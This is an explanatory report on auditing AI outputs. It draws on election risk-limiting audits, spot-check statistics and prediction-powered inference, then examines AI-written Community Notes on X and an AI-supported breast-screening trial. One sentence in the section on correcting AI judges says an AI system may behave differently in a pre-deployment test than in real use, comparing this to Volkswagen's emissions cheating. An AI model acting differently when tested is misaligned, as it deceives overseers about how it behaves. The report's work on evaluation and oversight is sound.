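Even voters who do notice may not be able to help. Appel and colleagues work through a case in which the software flips 5% of the votes, which shifts the margin by ten percentage points. If a tenth of voters check their ballots carefully and half of those notice when a vote has been flipped, one voter in 400 will ask for a new ballot. Officials can't do much with these complaints, because if they annulled every election in which one voter in 400 complained, a small group of voters could annul any election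 by lying.

The paper therefore adds two requirements. A voting system is contestable if it can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy whenever a software fault has changed that outcome. It is defensible if, whenever the reported outcome is right, officials can produce convincing public evidence that it is, whatever went wrong with the software. A strongly defensible system also lets them recover the right outcome from the ballots. Appel and colleagues know of only one practical technology that meets all these requirements: hand-marked paper ballots that officials keep secure, count by machine, audit by hand and can recount in full.

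The literature on contesting AI decisions is mostly written in support of the person affected, with less on how organisations can defend their decisions. But an organisation that uses AI needs a way to answer false complaints, or it will have no good reason to take any complaint seriously.

The argument about printed ballots also applies to which records to store. A job applicant's own documents are like a hand-marked ballot because they exist independently of the model that scores them, while a summary written by the same model is more like a machine-printed ballot. Reviewers who compare the score only with the summary may find that the two match and never learn that the summary left out a degree. The course notes *Auditing Elections* use the term "security theater" for an audit that relies on an untrustworthy paper trail.

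### How a risk-limiting audit works

A risk-limiting audit checks whether the reported winner really won, but does not confirm the exact tally. The risk limit, α, is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct the outcome if the outcome is wrong. Law or policy sets it in advance.

Officials must first check seals and custody records for signs that anyone has added, removed or altered paper ballots. They also need a ballot manifest, which *Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021), a guide from the international election-support organisation IFES, defines as a log of where and how officials have stored the ballots. With the manifest, "ballot 112 in box 40" identifies a single sheet of paper.

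Then they draw the sample in public. The machine's results must be final before the draw, or someone could adjust them to fit the chosen ballots. Texas rolled 20 ten-sided dice for its first statewide risk-limiting audit, in November 2026 (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). In audits of this kind, the digits are usually the starting value for a published program that lists the ballots to pull, so anyone can reproduce the list.

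People compare each sampled ballot with its machine record. If the sample gives strong enough evidence for the reported winner, the audit stops. Otherwise they draw more ballots, and if the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand and that count decides the outcome. The audit may involve unnecessary work when the reported result is correct, but it will not overturn that result.

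Some voting machines keep no record that auditors can match to individual ballots. Auditors can still use ballot polling, which Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe alongside comparison audits in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*. In ballot polling, people read a random sample of ballots and check whether the reported winner leads among them, as in an opinion poll. They need to read far more ballots when the race is close.

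### How many ballots are enough

Let m be the winner's margin as a share of all ballots cast. A misread ballot can distort the margin by at most two votes, which happens when the machine gives the winner a vote that belongs to the loser. So if the reported winner actually lost, the machine must have misread at least m/2 of the ballots. With a margin of 2%, that is one ballot in a hundred. The chance that n randomly drawn ballots all match the machine's record is then at most

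(1 − m/2)ⁿ

and the auditors could stop once this falls to α.

The rule that auditors use is slightly more cautious. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of course notes that follows a 2010 paper by the statistician Philip Stark, divides m/2 by a factor γ of about 1.04. If no discrepancy turns up, the sample size is approximately

n = 2γ ln(1/α) / m

At α = 5%, this comes to 312 ballots for a 2% margin and 63 for a 10% margin. The exact rule in the notes gives 310 and 61. Appel and colleagues use a rounder rule, 7 divided by the margin, which gives 350 and 70. The formula does not include the total number of ballots cast, so a large state needs hardly more checks than a small town with the same margin.

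The factor γ matters once the auditors find a mistake. Suppose the margin is 2% and the machine counted a ballot for the winner that people read as a vote for the loser. Under the rule in the notes, the audit then needs about 339 more ballots, which more than doubles the sample. Without γ, one such ballot would force a full hand count, even if somebody had just pulled the wrong sheet from the box. A smaller error, such as a vote for the loser that the scanner read as blank, adds about 68 ballots. A vote for the winner that the scanner read as blank reduces the number needed by about 41.

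The notes apply the rule to figures from a 2016 New Hampshire contest with a margin of about 2.3%. If auditors checked 200 ballots and found one error that had favoured the winner by a single vote, the measured risk would be 21%, well above a 5% limit. They would have to continue to about 333 ballots in total, assuming they found no more errors.

### Georgia and Texas in November 2026

Georgia's audit of the 2026 midterm elections was far larger than one would expect from these numbers. According to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026), the non-profit VotingWorks ran it for the state between 12 and 18 November, with a risk limit of 5%. It covered 20 contests, including all 14 races for Congress. People counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots. Some ballots were checked for more than one contest, so there were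 1,539,171 comparisons in all, and 99.98% matched the reported results. Officials said the other 0.02%, roughly 300 votes, was well within the error they expect from hand counting. With so few mismatches, people may have caused as many of them as the machines did.

The audit was so large mainly because Georgia compared whole batches. To check the machine's total for a batch, people have to count every ballot in it, and the average batch held about 1,750. Georgia's 2022 audit went through more than 231,000 ballot cards. Stark (2023) calculated that one of his methods, which checks single cards, would have needed about 1,300. An AI provider that publishes only an overall pass rate creates the same difficulty for its auditors. If it stores the verdict on each output, a few hundred checks may be enough.

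A match between the paper ballots and the machine count also cannot show whether the votes were printed correctly. Georgia introduced ballot-marking devices across the state in 2020. To the extent that these devices printed the ballots in 2026, the audit confirmed the count but could not confirm that the paper recorded what voters had chosen.

The public distrusted the Texas audit, which covered the Senate race that James Talarico had won by 12 percentage points. Radcliffe quotes the activist Joe Oltmann, who wrote "A dice roll is not an audit" and demanded a full hand count along with every custody record. The objection to sampling is weak. With a 12-point margin, the outcome could be wrong only if the machines had misread at least 6% of the ballots, and about 52 ballot-by-ballot comparisons would be enough at a 5% risk limit. The demand for custody records is more reasonable, because the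 arithmetic holds only if the paper ballots are genuine. Another critic, the former television correspondent Lara Logan, wanted officials to check whether the voters were eligible, which counting ballots cannot show.

### Three divided by n

The formula for ballots is a special case of a general rule for spot checks. If a share e of all outputs is wrong, then n random checks find no error with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for e gives approximately

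e = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So if people check 300 randomly chosen outputs and find nothing wrong, they can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of all the outputs are wrong. A single error among the 300 raises that bound to about 1.6%. To show that fewer than one output in a thousand is wrong, they would need 3,000 checks without an error.

An election's margin determines how many errors the result can tolerate. AI outputs usually have no such margin, so someone has to decide beforehand what error rate is acceptable and what to do if the sample exceeds it. Officials can count every ballot by hand, though slowly, but people can't read every output of a popular AI system, so the fallback may have to be withdrawing the system or restricting its use.

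Random checks can find errors that disagreement between AI judges does not reveal, such as the 29 items on which Kohli's nine models were all wrong. About 32 random checks among the 319 unanimous items would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one of these errors. Random checks also help identify false alarms. Comparing twenty randomly chosen "phantom" citations from İlter's first audit with the original PDFs would very probably have exposed the garbled text.

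### Correcting an AI judge with a few human verdicts

Simple spot checks don't use the thousands of verdicts that an AI judge has already given. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the judge's verdicts on every output with human verdicts on a small random sample. The differences between the two sets of verdicts on that sample show how far the judge's overall rate is off, and in which direction.

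Suppose an AI judge passes 90% of 10,000 outputs. People check 400 of them at random. In 8% of these the judge passed an output that people fail, and in 2% it was the other way round. The judge's pass rate is therefore too high by about 6 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is

90% − 8% + 2% = 84%

The uncertainty has two sources. The correction comes from only 400 outputs. For each of them, the human verdict minus the machine's is −1, 0 or +1, and these differences have a variance of 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The judge's own pass rate comes from 10,000 outputs and has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per output. The 95% margin of error is then

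1.96 × √(0.0964/400 + 0.09/10,000) = 0.031

or about 3.1 points. The 400 human verdicts alone would also have given an estimate of 84%, with a margin of 3.6 points.

This is a modest gain. To get from 3.6 to 3.1 points without the AI judge, people would have had to check about 538 outputs, so its 10,000 verdicts saved some 138 human checks. The method helps more when the judge is better. If the judge and the people disagreed on only 3% of outputs, 2.5% one way and 0.5% the other, the margin would be about 1.8 points, against 3.2 from people alone. With a poor judge, the simple version can give a wider margin than human checks alone. A later refinement gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are a poor guide to the human ones, and in the first example it would bring the margin just below 3 points.

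The result holds only if the 400 outputs are a random sample. If people check the outputs that users complained about, they will find more errors than usual, and the correction will be too large. The reviewers should also judge each output before they see the machine's verdict, since it may influence them. The outputs should come from real use, because an AI system may behave differently in a separate test beforehand. Appel and colleagues recall that Volkswagen programmed cars to behave well in emissions tests and differently on the road.

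### Disputed readings and rare disasters

This arithmetic treats the human verdict as correct. That is nearly true for ballots. *Testing Cannot Tell Whether Ballot-Marking Devices Alter Election Outcomes* (2019) describes the rate of truly ambiguous marks as "minuscule". Two people who read the same ballot will almost always agree, whatever their politics, but they may well disagree about whether a summary is fair or an answer is helpful.

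When reviewers disagree, the corrected rate estimates the judgments that similar reviewers would give, and the margin of error covers only chance variation in which outputs were sampled. If reviewers tend to overlook one kind of mistake, a larger sample will narrow the margin of error without removing that bias. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people passed some summaries containing wrong sentences that the models had caught. Prediction-powered inference would have treated the models' objections as errors and raised the pass rate to correct for them. Having two people judge each sampled output, and a third settle the differences, would at least show how much reviewers disagree.

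Ballots are also easier to audit because the error in any one ballot is at most two votes. According to the course notes on risk-limiting audits, an audit without such a limit would need a very large sample, because one huge error among the unread ballots could change the outcome. Nobody can give a similar limit for a medical summary, where one wrong dose may matter more than many clumsy sentences.

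Small samples tend to miss rare, dangerous errors. If five of 10,000 outputs are dangerous, a random sample of 400 has an 82% chance of containing none of them. To have a 95% chance of finding one particular output, people would need to check 9,500. The general form of the election method offers a partial remedy, in which auditors draw each ballot with a probability proportional to the largest error it could contribute. An auditor of AI outputs could likewise sample more heavily from summaries that mention drug doses and weight the results to allow for this, but somebody would have to guess beforehand where the dangerous errors will be.

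An election also produces only one result from all its ballots, so it doesn't matter if a few hundred misread ones are never corrected. But many AI verdicts each affect a different person. Suppose the 10,000 outputs in the example were job applications. The judge would have rejected about 200 that people would have accepted, and the sample of 400 would have found eight of them. The 84% estimate would be sound, but the other applicants, about 192 of them, would stay rejected unless someone reviewed each case.

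## AI-written Community Notes judged by volunteers on X

Community Notes is the fact-checking programme of the social network X. Volunteers write short corrections, called notes, to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if volunteers who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This scoring system makes use of the sincere disagreements that are common among readers of political corrections, unlike among people who count ballots. X let the first AI writer into the programme in September 2025. A year later, AI systems were writing more than half of the notes that users saw, and the volunteers' ratings still decided which notes appeared.

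### From a request to a displayed note

Anyone on X who doubts a post can press a button to request a note. Many people instead ask Grok, X's chatbot, whether the post is true. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by the team that runs Community Notes, describes how X uses these requests and questions to list posts for AI writers to work on. Human contributors don't need the lists and can write about any post as soon as they see it.

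According to X's developer documentation, a note has up to 280 characters of text, including a link to a source, and a label that classifies the post as misleading or not. A writer can submit one note per post. The form volunteers use to rate notes marks those from AI writers as AI-generated.

Volunteers choose between "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful", and tick reasons for their choice. An open-source program then gives the note one of three statuses. "Currently Rated Helpful" means X displays it under the post. "Currently Rated Not Helpful" means volunteers have rejected it. All other notes stay at "Needs More Ratings", where only contributors can see them. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X displays it and about five before X counts it as rejected.

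X is also testing collaborative notes. An experienced contributor requests a note, an AI immediately drafts it, and volunteers improve the draft through ratings and suggestions. Miller and colleagues excluded these notes from their figures, so the results below cover only notes that an AI or a person wrote alone.

### Why support from one side is not enough

The scoring program doesn't count votes. It fits a model that predicts how each volunteer will rate each note, with "helpful" counting as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

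predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall mean. The rater term iᵤ is high for volunteers who like most notes. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the volunteer and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when the two lean the same way. The note term iₙ is the approval that remains after accounting for the other terms, and X uses it to decide whether to display the note. The program infers the scale from who agrees with whom, without any information about politics, but in practice the scale closely matches left and right.

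Suppose the same 50 volunteers rate two notes. Forty lean left (fᵤ = −1) and ten lean right (fᵤ = +1). All rater terms are zero, and μ is 0.3.

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | All | Note factor fₙ | Note term iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 40 of 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 40 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 42 of 50 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

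For note A, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 on both sides. For note B, it predicts 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0 on the left and 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2 on the right. The predictions match the ratings for both notes. Note B has more supporters, but part of their support comes from a shared viewpoint.

The default threshold for display in X's open code is a note term of 0.40, so X would display note A but not note B. The threshold rises to 0.50 for notes whose critics keep ticking the same reasons. X would not reject note B either. It rejects a neutral note when the note's term falls below −0.05, but the limit is lower for notes that lean further to one side, and for note B it is −0.37. One-sided notes therefore tend to stay undecided, perhaps permanently.

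If only the 40 left-leaning volunteers had rated note B, their ratings would not show whether they liked it for its quality or for its politics. Any split of the surplus approval of 0.7 between the two would fit the ratings equally well. The program chooses a split by penalising large note terms more heavily than large viewpoint factors. If the penalty were five times as heavy, the program would attribute about 0.12 to the note and 0.58 to shared viewpoint, so unanimous support from one side would leave the note far below the threshold.

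### How an AI writer earns its quota

Anyone who signs up as a developer, with an account that doesn't already belong to a contributor, can run an AI writer through a public interface, the AI Note Writer API. When it opened in July 2025, X's announcement, which appears in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025), promised "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge." A new writer must first pass three automated checks on its latest 50 notes:

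- at least 95% of the notes must have links that open;
- a classifier must clear at least 98% of the notes of harassment and abuse;
- a small language model called ClaimOpinion scores whether each note addresses the post's claim without giving an opinion. At least 30% of the notes must beat the weakest fifth of displayed notes, and no more than 30% may score as low as the weakest twentieth.

None of these checks tests whether a note is true. A link only has to open, and the linked page could contradict the note, as the sources for Google's answer about Artemis II contradicted that answer. Miller and colleagues count 65 accounts that started the process by June 2026. Thirty-two of them published a note for volunteers to rate, and 19 were still active.

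After admission, an AI writer's quota depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (displayed − rejected) / (displayed + rejected + undecided)

A writer with 12 displayed notes, 2 rejected and 86 undecided has a hit rate of 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. The limit rises to 200 at 15% and 500 at 20% or above. New writers start at ten notes a day. To avoid penalizing writers for choosing obscure posts, X also calculates the rate over the last 14 days, leaving out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, and uses whichever is higher, this rate or the one over the last 100 notes. An account that has three of its last five decided notes rejected drops to five notes a day, and nobody can write more than five times their recent daily average.

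An AI writer's past success also determines which lists of posts it can use. The smallest list is open to every AI writer and contains about 428 posts a day, each with several requests for a note. The largest contains about 24,400 posts a day, including some on which a single person has asked Grok a question. To use it, a writer needs a hit rate of at least 5%, a rejection rate of at most 10%, and at least 100 more displayed notes than rejected notes in the last 90 days. Posts on the largest list are also newer, with a median age of about three hours when they arrive, compared with more than ten hours on the smallest.

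This gives operators of AI writers a strong reason to predict which notes volunteers will like. It also protects volunteers from large numbers of poor notes, which operators could otherwise submit with almost no effort.

### The Community Writer

The largest user of the interface is X's own system, the Community Writer. Two versions of Grok research each post and may skip it without writing a note. One of them, CN Grok, was further trained on Community Notes data. ClaimOpinion picks the best of up to three drafts from each version, and other models then try to filter out notes that would fail. One predicts whether volunteers will find the note helpful, another checks for mistakes that appeared in recent failed notes, and a third compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. After publication, a small statistical model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes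 notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

Miller and colleagues froze the system for 28 days in June 2026 to measure it. According to totals calculated from their figures, the AI writer drafted notes on about 240,000 posts, submitted notes on about 40,000 of them and had one displayed on about 3,600. So the automated checks stopped about five drafts in six, and volunteers then approved about one in eleven of the rest. The AI writer's notes made up 41% of all notes that volunteers could rate and 52% of those that X displayed, but received only 22% of the ratings. That efficiency comes partly from the deletions, which spare volunteers from rating failed notes. But the deletions may also remove an accurate note before anyone else sees it, if its first raters happen to be hostile.

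Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human note at all, which they take as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. It could also mean that no person would have written a note on those posts anyway, or that volunteers give up when an AI note always appears first.

The overall numbers suggest some displacement. The daily number of displayed notes grew by 86% between September 2025, when nearly all came from people, and September 2026. In that second month, six accounts run by X wrote 55% of displayed notes, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, an analysis by a researcher of online rumours. Everyone else therefore wrote at most 45%, and

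1.86 × 0.45 = 0.84

so X displayed at least 16% fewer human notes than a year earlier. The two counts do not cover exactly the same days, and volunteers may have lost interest for other reasons. Even so, readers got many more corrections in total, and fewer of them came from people.

### Two studies with opposite results

Two studies from outside X compared AI and human notes from the programme's first months. X displayed AI notes less often than human notes in the first study, but about twice as often in the second.

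Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. In all, 42,521 volunteers gave 108,169 ratings. X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones.

The AI notes mostly came too late, because at that time X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note straight away. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings, and the median AI note received 22.

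Fewer ratings mean a lower score, even if the raters are just as enthusiastic. The scoring program pulls every note term towards zero with a fixed force λ, and a note with many ratings resists it better. If n volunteers rate a note higher than the rest of the model predicts, by d on average, the note term comes out as

iₙ = n × d / (n + λ)

If d is 0.48 and λ is 5 (a made-up value), a note with 51 ratings scores 0.44 and X displays it, while a note with 22 ratings scores 0.39 and stays hidden.

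Li and Bakker therefore also compared single ratings. Volunteers in the middle of the viewpoint scale rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, on the scale from 0 to 1. The advantage depends on the volunteer's viewpoint f:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The AI notes' advantage shrinks to zero at about f = 0.55 on the right but not until about f = −1 on the left. With volunteers sorted into three groups instead, the advantage is about 0.10 in the middle and on the left but only 0.01 on the right. So the AI notes did at least as well as human notes with every group, but right-leaning volunteers hardly preferred them. The advantage also varied by topic, from large on health and conspiracy theories to close to zero on posts about AI-generated content.

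The study also recalculated the scores using only volunteers who had rated every note on a post. AI notes again scored higher, with a mean of 0.21 against 0.18. The share of notes that would have been displayed did not differ significantly.

The second study, *AI Writers on Community Notes*, comes from the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes government regulation of content moderation. It covers all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. AI writers produced 31,464 of them. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones.

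Most of the contradiction probably comes from the choice of posts. AI writers work from lists of posts on which users have requested a note, and many people see such posts. Human volunteers write about anything, including cryptocurrency spam that few others see, and most of their notes never get enough ratings. The R Street Institute compared all AI notes with all human notes, while Li and Bakker looked at human notes on posts that their AI had also chosen. X displayed 18.02% of those human notes, double the general rate for human notes and almost exactly the rate the R Street Institute found for AI notes. The two studies covered different periods and writers, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that much of the AI writers' lead came from better-chosen posts.

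The R Street Institute also looked only at notes with a final verdict, which excluded those with too few ratings. Of these, volunteers had approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. This comparison is better but still imperfect, because the AI and human notes still covered different sets of posts. It would also overstate the success of a writer that deletes its failing notes before volunteers can reject them, as the Community Writer now does.

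The timing disadvantage has since disappeared. In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote the first surviving note on 60% of the posts that also had a note from someone else.

### Notes that nobody decides

Most notes never get a verdict. DiResta puts the share of undecided notes at 88% and says it has hardly changed in three years. AI has made it much easier to write a note, but a volunteer still has to read the post, the note and perhaps the source before rating it. According to Miller and colleagues, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings and so had practically no chance of appearing.

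The R Street Institute estimates that if volunteers rated the 7,040 AI notes that still lack enough ratings, X would display about 6,193 more corrections. The estimate assumes that these notes are as good as the rated ones, but they may well be worse, since volunteers can skip notes they don't find helpful. The institute suggests showing volunteers notes from writers with a good record first, and adding AI raters whose votes would count for less than human ones. Prioritising proven writers would probably get more notes displayed, but it would also favour those who are already ahead. AI raters would bring back the problem of correlated errors, because raters trained similarly to the AI writers might rate those writers' incorrect notes as helpful.

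Notes that do appear often come late. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by the non-profit ISD, reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a displayed note, while most people see a post in its first hours. In the R Street Institute's data, rating alone took a median of about six hours for both AI and human notes, so faster writing can remove only part of the delay.

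Volunteers also spend time reviewing notes on posts that don't need them. When they marked an AI note as unhelpful, the most common reason was that the post did not need a note (50.6% of cases, compared with 42.4% for human notes). For example, volunteers rightly rejected two accurate AI notes. One explained where a character in a meme came from, but the post was a joke. The other said that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there.

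### Partisan subjects

The requirement for agreement across viewpoints keeps many well-supported notes off the posts where they might matter most. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral election. An influencer took screenshots of the Associated Press website while it was updating the vote count, and presented the changing numbers as proof of fraud. Elon Musk, who owns X, spread the claim. The governor of California, the Associated Press and law enforcement all disputed it. Both people and AI systems wrote notes, but X displayed none of them.

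The scoring model should behave this way when one side rejects a note. X also filters notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines, and the R Street Institute points out that this filter can hold back a note that most of its raters support. On political subjects, X displays 15.8% of notes by AI writers and 5.7% of notes by people, though AI writers also choose their posts differently.

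The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports on an investigation by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, into false claims that went uncorrected before the midterm elections of November 2026. NewsGuard collected posts with false claims about the elections and found notes on only 13 of them; 93.1% had none. If that percentage refers to posts, the sample contained about 190. Four of the false claims came from Musk, and none of those carried a note. X did not respond to the news agency's request for comment.

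The figure measures coverage of one partisan subject in one season. It combines posts on which nobody wrote a note with posts on which volunteers left a good note undecided, and the two problems need different remedies. More AI-written notes could help with the first but would do little for the second unless their wording was acceptable to both sides.

More true notes would appear if the rules for display were easier, but ISD warns that trust in the programme might fall if X applied notes more often to controversial posts. DiResta still supports the basic idea, because a correction from other users can reach people who distrust professional fact-checkers. They would have less reason to trust these corrections if their political opponents alone could get a note displayed.

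Organised groups can also use the ratings to take a note down. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note refuting a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note reached helpful status after about three hours. The account behind the story then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and within about a day the note was undecided again, though the timing does not prove that the campaign caused the change. The journalists found at least twenty similar appeals on this channel and one other. A displayed note loses its status if its score drops just 0.01 below the threshold, so a note that barely passed would not need many new unhelpful ratings to lose it.

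Another reason AI writers have trouble with political rumours is that they cannot always read what officials publish. DiResta's own bot drafts corrections to election rumours, several models check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before volunteers see it. But many state and local government websites block bots, and election officials often answer rumours on Facebook or X, where a person can read the reply but the bot may not be able to fetch it. The bot then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the information elsewhere.

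The R Street Institute's data shows the same dependence. AI notes mostly cite news agencies, the BBC and fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. In 2025, Meta stopped paying outside fact-checkers in the United States and moved to community notes there. If other companies follow and professional fact-checking shrinks, AI note writers will have less to cite.

### Who runs the bots

X presented the interface as a way for the world to create AI writers, but eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Indicator, a publication about online deception, calculated this figure from X's public data and described the operators as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, responded that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number on display.

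X itself turned out to run some of the AI writer accounts. When X's engineers published their paper and the code of the Community Writer in the autumn, DiResta and two colleagues at Indicator matched the accounts with the public data. In September, six accounts run by X had written more than 90% of all notes from AI writers. The R Street Institute had earlier warned that nobody outside X knew who ran the accounts, but had still argued against regulation on the grounds that the most productive writers belonged to small operators. X's records let anyone count every note by every account but did not show who owned the accounts, and two careful analyses got the ownership wrong or left it open.

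Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer gets no special treatment. They say it runs outside the company's internal systems, uses the same interface, passes the same tests and has the same quotas as everyone else, and that volunteers judge its notes by the same rules. DiResta accepts that the volunteers remain a real filter and that X's notes may simply be better. But by DiResta's count, only about 9% of them are displayed, counting deleted notes. That rate is no better than those of other leading bots and worse than those of some of the most prolific human writers.

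X has more resources than outside developers, even if the same rules may apply to both. Drafting notes on 240,000 posts in a month would cost an unpaid outsider a great deal. Unlike X's engineers, outsiders also have to pay for Grok or for access to posts on X, which are among the most cited sources in notes. The daily limit of 500 notes applies to each account, and X has six accounts. X also forbids using its interfaces or content to train a foundation model, so outsiders may not be allowed to build an equivalent of CN Grok.

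X cannot publish a note without the volunteers' approval, but it now has a large influence on which posts get a draft, which sources the draft cites and how the draft presents the issue. Community Notes was meant to take such choices away from the company. X allows more outside scrutiny than most companies because it has released the prompts and most of the surrounding code. An outsider could test whether the Community Writer is less likely to draft notes on Musk's posts by running the prompts on his posts and on similar posts by other people, then comparing how often the system produces a draft.

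### Helpful and true

X displays a note when volunteers with different viewpoints find it helpful, which does not guarantee that it is true. The three evaluations measured ratings and the statuses that follow from them, and none had experts check a sample of AI notes for accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate, but it appeared in 2024, before X allowed AI writers, and medical claims are easier to look up than new political rumours.

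There are reasons to expect notes rated helpful to be true more often than not. Volunteers who dislike a note's conclusion have a motive to look for mistakes in it, and an error that favours one side will probably annoy the other. These volunteers can open the source and tick that it doesn't support the note, and X displays the note only if enough of them rate it helpful.

The method is weaker against errors that favour neither side. It looks for agreement between people who differ along one scale, roughly from left to right. Volunteers at both ends may know equally little about pharmacology, or be equally inclined to trust a tidy note that links to a respectable newspaper. Their mistakes are then correlated, and a hundred ratings may contain little more information than a few. In its final round, the scoring code counts only volunteers whose earlier ratings matched the eventual verdict at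 least 66% of the time. This screens out careless raters, but it also gives the others a reason to rate as they expect the majority to.

The Community Writer's automated checks can share these blind spots, because most of them were trained on past ratings. CN Grok was trained to write the kind of notes volunteers had found helpful, ClaimOpinion and the helpfulness filter were trained to predict volunteers' verdicts, and the deletion model uses their first votes. If volunteers tend to overlook a certain kind of error, this training does not discourage it. The main exception is the comparison of screenshots with sources, which covers only posts with pictures or video.

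X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so anyone can repeat the calculation behind a verdict. In a separate and much smaller effort, professional fact-checkers could test the notes' accuracy by drawing 300 displayed AI notes at random and verifying each against its sources, without seeing the ratings. If they found no errors, the error rate among displayed AI notes would probably be no higher than about 1%. A second sample, drawn from notes that stayed undecided, would show how many accurate corrections the volunteers did not get to or could not agree on.

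## Radiologists and fact-checkers working beside an AI

X displays a note only after about ten volunteers have rated it, but in many workplaces that use AI, one person decides each case, often with the AI's suggestion on the screen. Laws and company policies rely on that person to catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers have tested this arrangement most thoroughly in breast screening, where a biopsy or later diagnosis usually shows who was right.

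### One reader or two

Breast screening programmes invite women for regular mammograms (breast X-rays). European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every scan. Difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. This small gain takes twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

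The team therefore tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need a second reader. Their trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), enrolled women at four sites in Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. Software randomly assigned 105,934 of them to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the group's scans. The same sixteen radiologists read scans for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

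Radiologists in the AI group could see the risk score from the start. The system also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more, but it hid the marks until the radiologist switched them on. Radiologists were told to read the scan without the marks first, and to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found, the false positives and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

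| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

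With AI support, the radiologists found 29% more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The protocol set a limit of 20% more interval cancers with AI support. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support stayed within the limit. A news report by ecancer stated that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, but the trial does not establish this, since the confidence interval also allows for an increase of up to 18%.

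The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. AI support led to 76 more cancers being found at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm, in which case treating them was unnecessary. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the mildest type of early cancer, which suggests that few of the 65 were harmless. But the trial covered only one screening round in one country (AJMC, 2026), and only later rounds can show whether that is right.

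In MASAI, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the AI's highest risk group, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. In Lång and colleagues' safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, the AI put 490 scans in this group. The radiologists recalled 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. If they had recalled everyone in the group, up to 301 more healthy women would have had further tests, adding about half to the 617 false positives among all women screened with AI.

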